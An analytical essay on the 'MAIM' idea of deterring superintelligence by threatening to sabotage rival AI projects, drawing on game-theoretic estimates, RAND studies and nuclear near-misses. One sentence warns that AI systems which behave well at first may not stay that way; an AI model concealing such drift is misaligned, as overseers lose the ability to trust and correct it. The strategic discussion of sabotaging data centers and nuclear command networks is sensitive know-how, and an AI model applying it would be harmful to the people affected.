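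Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws, too, often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI" would be too vague to affect a rival's plans, so states would have to keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments.

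A vague threat can deter, but violations are harder to recognize in AI research than in cyberattacks. When a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, everyone knows that something has happened, and the only uncertainty is whether the damage is bad enough to provoke a response. With AI research, a government may be unsure both where its rival would draw the line and whether its own companies have already crossed it.

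Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. This could work if the attack and its purpose were clear, which rules out covert sabotage. Even an open cyberattack might leave the target unsure whether the attacker objected to the size of its data center, the abilities of its latest model or how much research it had automated. The attacker would still have to explain where its red line was.

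Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that poor visibility is a problem with the race itself, not with MAIM. But MAIM still has to work despite poor visibility, so its supporters need to show that governments can tell a recursion from ordinary progress.

### How close was the line in late 2026?

Google DeepMind's figures from late 2026 are a useful test of how clear this red line would be. AI now writes more than 75 percent of the company's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement, which the article describes as AI doing nearly 75 percent of the work, rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

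This is not an intelligence recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because people still direct most of the work. Even the share of work that counts as autonomous depends on the definition used. Huxiu explains that the remaining 12 percent of changes counted as fully autonomous if a human gave instructions in fewer than three rounds. A foreign intelligence agency would need Google's internal records to calculate the share under a stricter or looser rule.

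Google has also described its progress in ways that are hard to reconcile. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. The company credited the model's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organizational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than full autonomy. A rival government could easily take the report as reassurance, then take the interview as an announcement that recursive self-improvement had begun.

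Huxiu supports the more cautious account and describes current practice as faster research with humans in the loop. One of its arguments is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If AI works 100 times as fast as people but can do only half of the research, the research as a whole becomes about twice as fast. If AI can do 90 percent, research becomes about 9 times as fast, and at 99 percent, about 50 times.

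This is why AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its research. It also makes a red line harder to monitor, because most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few human tasks. A rival that waited for a large increase in speed might see little change for years and then have very little time to respond.

Even specialists with much better access than a foreign spy agency would have trouble measuring how good AI is at research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for METR, a group that tests AI systems. They report fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research, and growing difficulty in measuring that progress. A rival, however, would care most about private models that outsiders cannot test at all.

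Experts also disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it a mundane extension of earlier tools.

If governments treated self-improving AI as a red line, they should be getting nervous. But the clearest public calls for limits on it have come from AI companies. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that Congress make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model for further AI research, Huxiu reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for gradual limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. A waiting period could give rivals more time to see what a new model can do, but it would be a rule for American companies, not a threat from China.

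In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, there was no sign of threats or sabotage against AI progress. The United States has since tightened those controls, most recently in November 2026, but the new rule depends on how much computing power a data center supplies to Chinese companies, not on whether anyone is automating AI research. The rule looks more like ordinary competition than enforcement of a red line.

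Rivals may already have acted in secret. Successful sabotage could look like a disappointing training run, and diplomats could have delivered warnings in private. But sabotage cannot deter a company that does not know about it, and any private warnings have not stopped Google's chief from publicly crediting recursive self-improvement for his lab's success. Either governments do not think AI projects are close to the point where they would intervene, or they have not yet convinced developers that passing that point would be dangerous.

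## Would states carry out the threat, and would it lead to war?

A government that had found a rival's dangerous AI project, and could disrupt it, would still have to decide whether to attack. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, writes that an AI race leads to war only if it gives some leader a motive to use force and that leader then decides the likely consequences are acceptable. MAIM can work only if the motive is strong enough to overcome the fear of retaliation, because otherwise the threat of sabotage restrains nobody, but a motive that strong could also start a war.

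### A promise that nobody can make binding

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so governments that foresee how a war would end should both prefer a settlement that gives them roughly the same result without the fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they may fight anyway. One reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a state that is about to become much stronger has no way to guarantee that it won't use its new strength. The political scientist Robert Powell later traced several kinds of war to this problem and found that bargaining fails when power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount.

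An invented example shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose a state holds 45 percent of everything it disputes with a rival, such as territory, influence and the safety of its own regime. If the rival gains a decisive advantage, the state's share will fall to 5 percent. If it attacks now, it expects to end up with 30 percent, because the war will be destructive and might go badly.

Let p be the probability the state assigns to its rival gaining the advantage. Waiting is then worth 45 × (1 − p) + 5 × p, or 45 − 40p. Attacking is worth 30, so it is better when p is above 37.5 percent.

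At p = 60 percent, for instance, waiting is worth only 21. Both sides might do better with a deal that gave the state 35 percent permanently, since the state would get more than it expects from a war and the rival would avoid the damage. But even if the rival offered such a deal sincerely, nothing would stop it from taking the rest once it had a decisive advantage, so the state has no reason to rely on the offer.

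Governments also have options short of war. Suppose covert sabotage would halve the chance that the rival succeeds, but expected retaliation would take away 5 points. Sabotage is then worth 40 − 20p, which is better than waiting if p is above 25 percent and better than war if p is below 50 percent. A worried government would therefore start with the less violent response, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. But if the sabotage failed and p later rose to 60 percent, war would be the better choice by the same reasoning.

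These thresholds might stop a government from attacking or sabotaging a project because of a single alarm. In the earlier example of an intelligence agency watching 12 labs, only about 16 percent of alarms were correct, so a government that understood this would do neither. But leaders in a crisis may be less careful, and they may think they have little time to look for more evidence.

### Nuclear weapons also shield the racer

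The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so a serious attack could leave the attacker far worse off than in the example. If attacking is worth only 5 percent, the state never gains by it. Even if its rival is certain to gain a decisive advantage, waiting leaves the state no worse off than attacking would. The racer's nuclear weapons therefore help protect its data centers.

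It also matters what weapons the trailing state has. If Fearon is right that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would keep much of what it had. Suppose it kept 30 percent instead of 5. Waiting would then be worth at least 30, so the state would gain nothing by choosing a war that was also worth 30.

A government is most tempted to go to war if it expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, so their theory gives states a strong reason to attack. But the rival's nuclear weapons would still work at the time of the attack, so it would be as dangerous as any other attack on a nuclear power.

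Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. In a nuclear crisis, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. This gives some support to MAIM, because a state that fears for its survival might accept more risk than one that only wants to win a technological race. But if the racing state also believes that its survival depends on winning, both will keep raising the risk of war.

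Threats of smaller attacks are more believable. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, though even the target government cannot be certain in advance where the threshold lies, and it may not have set one yet. A saboteur therefore has to do enough damage to matter without provoking nuclear retaliation.

### Delaney's one in four

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who had criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford, later estimated how likely it is to work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur. He divides the argument into three premises and gives his confidence in each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

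1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Delaney's confidence in the first premise depends partly on how fast AI improves. If it improved too fast, China might not notice in time, and if it improved too slowly, the United States might never get a decisive lead. He thinks a transition of months to years would leave China time to react. But he reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so China might be watching for the wrong signs.

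The argument for the second premise is that governments will take extraordinary risks to protect their sovereignty, and that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change. One argument against it is that China might expect to copy or steal American advances. Mueller adds that an attack could then be counterproductive, because it would disrupt the research China hoped to exploit. China would also fear escalation. According to Delaney, it seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know was not nuclear.

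On the third premise, Delaney thinks most Americans would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. By limiting its own AI, China might also make it easier for Washington to back down. But American hawks could portray any concession as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington might think China was bluffing.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that AI development slows by at least six months, and possibly by much more. But his second premise already includes a delay that long, and the chance that the first two premises are both true is 42 percent. The 17-point difference between 42 and 25 percent is the chance that China carries out a damaging attack and the United States does not back down.

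The estimate changes a lot with the inputs. Only the first row below uses Delaney's figures, and the others are illustrations:

| Assumptions | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | All three hold | China attacks, US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| China trusts its nuclear deterrent to survive superintelligence | 20% | 60% | 60% | 7% | 5% |
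| China is more willing to attack | 70% | 90% | 60% | 38% | 25% |
| Washington is more defiant | 70% | 60% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Washington is more defiant, and China knows it | 70% | 30% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| MAIM's logic is nearly certain | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 8% |

A more determined China makes both success and confrontation more likely. A more defiant United States makes success less likely, and it makes confrontation more likely unless China recognizes the defiance and holds back. A confrontation might not become a war, since the United States might repair its data centers and continue. Success is also possible without an attack, because American leaders who expected one might decide not to race.

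These are one researcher's judgments about events with no close precedent, but they are useful because they show that several premises must all hold for MAIM to work. A supporter who gives each premise an 80 percent chance should give MAIM only about a 50 percent chance of working.

### When is a preventive attack most likely?

The most systematic study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It combines a set of variables with three scenarios for how an AI race could lead to war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four main variables in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

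The first variable is the expected shift in the balance of power. A state has more reason to attack if it expects the shift to be large, fast and lasting. As Pruet and colleagues also argue, waiting is easier to tolerate if the shift is gradual. In the invented example, this variable determines how far the state's share would fall and how likely the fall is.

States also consider how well an attack would work. Covert sabotage may delay a rival by only weeks. The third factor is the harm an attack could bring on the attacker, including retaliation and a wider war. This is probably the strongest reason for nuclear powers not to attack each other.

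The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger. Britain has much less to fear from an American lead than China does, although the shift in power would be just as large. Relations between the United States and China could therefore affect the risk of war even if neither country changed its AI program.

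The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts it first. Leaders who thought their enemies were committed to destroying them might risk an attack if they believed that force could prevent this without a general war.

Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI would have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation, while a state that is behind would have to attack a rival at least as strong as itself.

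This is awkward for MAIM, which expects lagging states to restrain the leader. If the finding is right, a leader that got past their threats might then attack their AI projects. The commitment problem would apply here too, because the leader could not trust the others to stay content with second place once they had their own AGI.

The four variables depend on what leaders believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers expect AGI to have limited effects on the battlefield. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

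Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who do not take advanced AI seriously will not prepare for it, but leaders who do are more likely to attack. MAIM's supporters face the same dilemma, since their deterrent works only if governments believe superintelligence could bring total power, and that belief also makes a preventive war most likely.

Proposals for protecting data centers also conflict directly. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing and hardening them and building spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable. Hardening would make an attack less tempting, but it would also remove the threat meant to keep states from building superintelligence. The choice depends partly on whether a war or an unrestrained race is the greater danger.

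### Would the threat be believed?

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation may make threats of sabotage hard to believe. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could therefore risk nuclear war, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination instead.

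Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by citing the same American policy as proof that a vague threat can deter. But if the policy deters attacks on power grids, it may also deter attacks on the data centers those grids supply, which would weaken their case that states would carry out sabotage.

The escalation ladder is a better answer to doubts that a government would carry out its threat, since the government can start with small attacks and show that it is willing to go further. Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could make a threat more believable. But it would also give the racing state time to repair the damage, strengthen its defenses and prepare to retaliate.

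Wildeford and Delaney add that a state may hesitate to attack if it is unsure the attack will work. Mueller's chapter suggests that this depends on how much the state stands to lose by trying. A state stands to lose a lot in an invasion, so a low chance of success is a good reason not to try. It would risk very little in some attacks on AI, so it might try them even if they would probably fail. Doubts about effectiveness may therefore discourage missile strikes more than hacking.

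International norms are another obstacle. Governments regard training AI as legitimate and bombing data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but nuclear deterrence became familiar only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and years of crises. Law could be slower to change. Mueller notes that a preemptive war against an imminent attack may be legal, but a preventive war usually is not.

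Wildeford and Delaney point out that the gap between rivals may never be large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could create such a gap. If so, China would have little reason to act until the recursion was close, and would then have to decide quickly.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could defy the threat. It could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centers and hide its progress. They admit this would be risky, but it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, which some people in Washington may not want to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would continue under growing pressure. If it did, they say, its rivals could consider "sober next steps". They do not say what those steps would be, though their escalation ladder ends in attacks beyond the AI project.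 The standoff would be most dangerous if the state continued, because deterrence would have failed and its rivals would have to accept the project or fight.

### The RAND critics and the risk of acting early

In March 2025, soon after the MAIM paper came out, Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr published a critical commentary. They doubted that sabotage would deter a determined state and warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early.

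Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race and think some escalation is unavoidable without cooperation. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, workable sabotage makes war less likely because it gives such countries an alternative.

The option of sabotage could work as a safety valve, as hoped. In the invented example, it raises the threshold for war from 37.5 to 50 percent, but it lowers the threshold for any attack from 37.5 to 25 percent. States would therefore attack each other more often but less violently, and whether this reduced the risk of a major war would depend on how often small attacks led to larger ones.

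Retaliation in kind might not discourage sabotage either. The RAND critics observe that a state losing the race may be glad to trade its own AI program for its rival's. If China destroyed an American project and the United States destroyed a less advanced Chinese one in return, China might consider that a good result. This makes China's threat of sabotage more believable. But it also means that to deter sabotage, Washington would have to threaten something China valued more than its AI program, which would make a wider war more likely.

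Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has since proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### What governments have done before

Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programs and sometimes carried them out. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would tolerate or join American action against China's program, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage. According to a State Department analysis, however, a Chinese bomb probably would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its bomb the next month.

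This decision fits the RAND framework well. The officials expected a modest shift in power, could not be sure of finding every important facility and feared a wider war. They also turned out to be right that the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, and a leader who had exaggerated the danger might have started an unnecessary war.

Five years later, the Soviet Union was fighting China along their border, and Soviet officials hinted that they might attack its nuclear facilities. By then China had tested several weapons, though it had few ways to deliver them. The Soviet Union did not attack, but Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to prepare for war. They also agreed to talks on the border dispute, perhaps partly because of the threat, but they continued their nuclear program.

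On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad in a single raid. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate effectively. Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret program to enrich uranium, which was still running when the Gulf War began in 1991. Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq more determined to build one. Either way, the raid encouraged secrecy, and similar secrecy would make an AI project harder to monitor.

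Hendrycks and Khoja prefer Iran as a precedent. Israel began a large attack on Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and American bombers struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz on June 22. After giving warning, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within two days. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, with aims well beyond the nuclear program, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in that campaign. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was severely disrupted.

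The attacks on Iran show that governments can be willing to carry out threats to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous technology. But deterrence had already failed by then, since Iran had continued to enrich uranium through years of threats, sanctions, sabotage and assassinations. The two rounds of fighting also escalated very differently, although they took place less than nine months apart and involved the same main opponents. Iran's limited response in 2025 was a very poor guide to its response in the next round.

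Whenever governments went ahead, the target had no nuclear weapons and the attacker was much stronger in the air. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from attacking China, even when its nuclear forces were small or did not yet exist. This record suggests a powerful state might sabotage a weak state's AI project, but it gives little reason to expect China to bomb American data centers or the United States to bomb Chinese ones.

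### Data centers are already targets in war

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted cloud services in the region and showed that a country far weaker than China can hit expensive computing facilities without hypersonic missiles.

Iran was already under attack when it made these strikes, and it hit many kinds of targets in the Gulf. It was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The strikes therefore support the claim that data centers are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about whether a government at peace would start a conflict by hitting one.

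Mueller warns that AI facilities could come under attack in a war with other causes. In a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or put pressure on its leaders. Delaney also thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting. Such attacks might delay a dangerous project, but only as a side effect, and the war could make both governments more determined to build military AI.

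### What games and exercises suggest

Nobody can test MAIM in a real crisis, so researchers study it through mathematical games and exercises with human players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games. If the states play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. When the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, the states can cooperate under some conditions to limit that spread. The first result supports MAIM's claim that rivals have reason to sabotage each other, but the states carry out the sabotage, which a deterrent is supposed to make unnecessary.

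People in exercises may want to know more before they act. In the Two Moonshots scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave China a durable advantage. That question is the first variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework, and participants evidently did not take the answer for granted. They also often favored capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies overcome bottlenecks, which would speed up the American side of the race.

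The two games described by David Abecassis, in which sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them, are weak evidence. Even if sabotage stopped AI development in half of all such games, there would be a one in four chance of not seeing that outcome in either of two games. Players also know that no one will die if they misjudge their opponent, so they may attack more readily than a president would, or stay calmer than a president who has been told that the country has only weeks to act.

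## What does the nuclear record say about relying on deterrence?

The nuclear standoff has lasted for generations, far longer than the few days of a war game. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and seven other countries have since followed. Under MAIM, states would threaten an AI project rather than a nation, so the nuclear record is not direct evidence that MAIM would work. But it is still the best evidence available on whether governments can safely rely on threats for a long time.

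In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) count the absence of total war between the superpowers among the great successes of the 20th century, and think deterrence was central to it. The case is strong, because great powers had fought two world wars in the previous half century and the United States and the Soviet Union had many occasions for a third. Nuclear powers also seem to limit the fights they get into. India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, but the conflict ended within days without either side using a nuclear weapon.

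Deterrence alone cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war. Until 1949 the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it did not. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Those restraints presumably persisted after the Soviet Union got the bomb. Luck also helped, as the closest calls show.

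### Two near-misses

In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were chasing one of them, B-59, which had to surface that night to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In recollections published by the National Security Archive (2022), he described planes passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire.

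The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had started. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

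Some of this is uncertain. Ketov was not on B-59, and Arkhipov only said that a captain in that position could have ordered a dive and then used his weapons. Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive also published. In it, Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater, then consulted Arkhipov and another officer and decided to surface. Nobody knows whether a nuclear attack on American ships would have led to general war, but it is hard to think of a day when that would have been more likely. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out of the crisis by then, but the threat of retaliation could do little to restrain a captain who believed the war had already begun.

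The other near-miss began on November 9, 1979, when software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

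There was another false alarm in June 1980. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip, which had made a NORAD computer put 2s in place of zeros and report first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. During one of these false alarms, William Odom, a military aide, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. and eventually told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang back to say that other warning systems had detected no missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates Odom's call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. The later date fits better with the figure of 2,200, which contains only 2s and zeros.

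People can read these alarms in opposite ways. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there would be more false alerts, but that the people who checked the data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The checkers did catch the errors each time. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have been more nervous if the same fault had occurred during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Odom was also worried, and in the fall of 1979 he argued against a new option to launch missiles while under attack because the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019).

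### How small risks add up

A 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to about 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century.

Nobody knows whether 1 percent is the right figure. The table shows how little the long peace reveals about it, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in the 77 years since 1949 | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
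|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3% | 10% | 78% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

The record makes a 5 percent annual risk of nuclear war look implausible. But 77 years without nuclear war would be expected if the risk were 0.1 percent a year and not very surprising if it were 1 percent, and those two rates imply very different chances of war in the long run.

Near-misses don't show whether deterrence will fail in the long run, because nobody knows how likely Savitsky would have been to fire if the stairway had been clear, or how many near-misses there have been. The submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 story quiet for almost 40 years, and other crews may have kept theirs quiet for longer. The risk also changes over time, and was surely much higher in 1962 than in 1995. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of a war ever happening would be only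 about 18 percent. Whether deterrence fails in the long run therefore depends on whether governments keep making it safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only "for some years", which should limit the total risk. But a new standoff, with vague red lines and no shared experience of crises, could easily be more dangerous per year than the nuclear one. A risk of 5 percent a year for a decade gives a total risk of about 40 percent, slightly more than 1 percent a year for 50 years.

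### Success breeds complacency

Temporary arrangements also tend to become permanent. Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, studies how this happened with nuclear weapons in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). When the bomb was new, many scientists and politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their security around the weapons and could not easily give them up.

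Rendall thinks nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but much worse. In his article summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he argues that this tradeoff is bad for humanity as a whole but may look good to whoever is alive at the time. Each generation enjoys the peace and will probably die before a major war breaks out. The next generation faces the same choice and has the same reason to put off acting.

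He does not think people are consciously this cynical. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most do not list it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a worry for the distant future and one they can do nothing about. A politician with only a few years in office has even less reason to act.

This argument about incentives does not show that deterrence must fail. Governments have sometimes acted on the danger, usually after a scare. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But Rendall's argument is a real problem for MAIM, whose supporters expect states to use the time it gives them to negotiate inspections. If a few years passed without a disaster, leaders might conclude that threats alone were enough. Rendall and colleagues expect a similar mistake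 if AI developers seem to have solved alignment, since systems that behave well at first may not stay that way.

### Treaties did some of the work

Cold War stability rested on agreements as well as threats. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It let each country defend only two areas, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The limits were meant to ensure that neither side would feel safe enough to strike first, or need to build more missiles to get through the other's defenses.

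Each government checked on the other with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide banned work from them. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, so the dispute was resolved without military force, though it took six years.

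Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year.

There was no nuclear war in the 23 years before the ABM Treaty, or in the 24 years since the United States left it in 2002, so it would be too strong to say that treaties kept the peace. They probably did make deterrence cheaper and less nerve-racking. The years before the treaty included the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, links the American withdrawal to Russia's work on new weapons that can get around missile defenses. The treaties also depended on deterrence,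 since neither side would have accepted being defenseless if it couldn't retaliate.

Most of this structure is gone. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing replaced it, so no treaty limits American and Russian strategic forces. In May, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, even though its chair had cut the draft to the most basic principles. Perry World House reports that nuclear powers are investing in deterrence instead. The United States is working on the Golden Dome missile shield, France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and China tested a missile over the Pacific in July.

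Perry World House doubts that the old model can work with three nuclear great powers instead of two. It is more hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for rules to keep up. Governments already find it easy to say that a human should always make the decision to launch. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have not agreed on what that means and have no way to enforce it.

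The end of the ABM Treaty is a bad sign for one part of MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal that rivals leave their data centers open to attack, as the superpowers once left their cities. The United States accepted that vulnerability for 30 years, then withdrew from the treaty so it could build missile defenses.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nikita Lalwani, who gave the November 2025 interview with Winter-Levy, describes three ways to take away a country's secure ability to launch a second strike: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that carry its order to fire, or shoot down whatever it launches.

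Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works in seawater, so navies have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones to investigate. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon mentions a suggestion to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

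An attacker also has to sink every submarine. Winter-Levy says a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its rival has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. The rival would sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of sinking them all, it would need a 99.9 percent chance against each.

Mobile launchers are more exposed. AI is good at finding patterns in large sets of images, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. The remedies are mostly simple, such as decoys, nets over roads and faster trucks.

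Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to stop a retaliatory strike. AI cannot do much about a bunker 700 meters underground, but it might disrupt the networks that connect the bunker to the missiles. Fearon's answer is to isolate those networks more strictly and use codes printed on paper. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a more alarming countermeasure, Perimeter, which could let a few officers in a bunker launch a nuclear strike if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear bombs were going off. Such a system preserves deterrence but makes an accident more likely.

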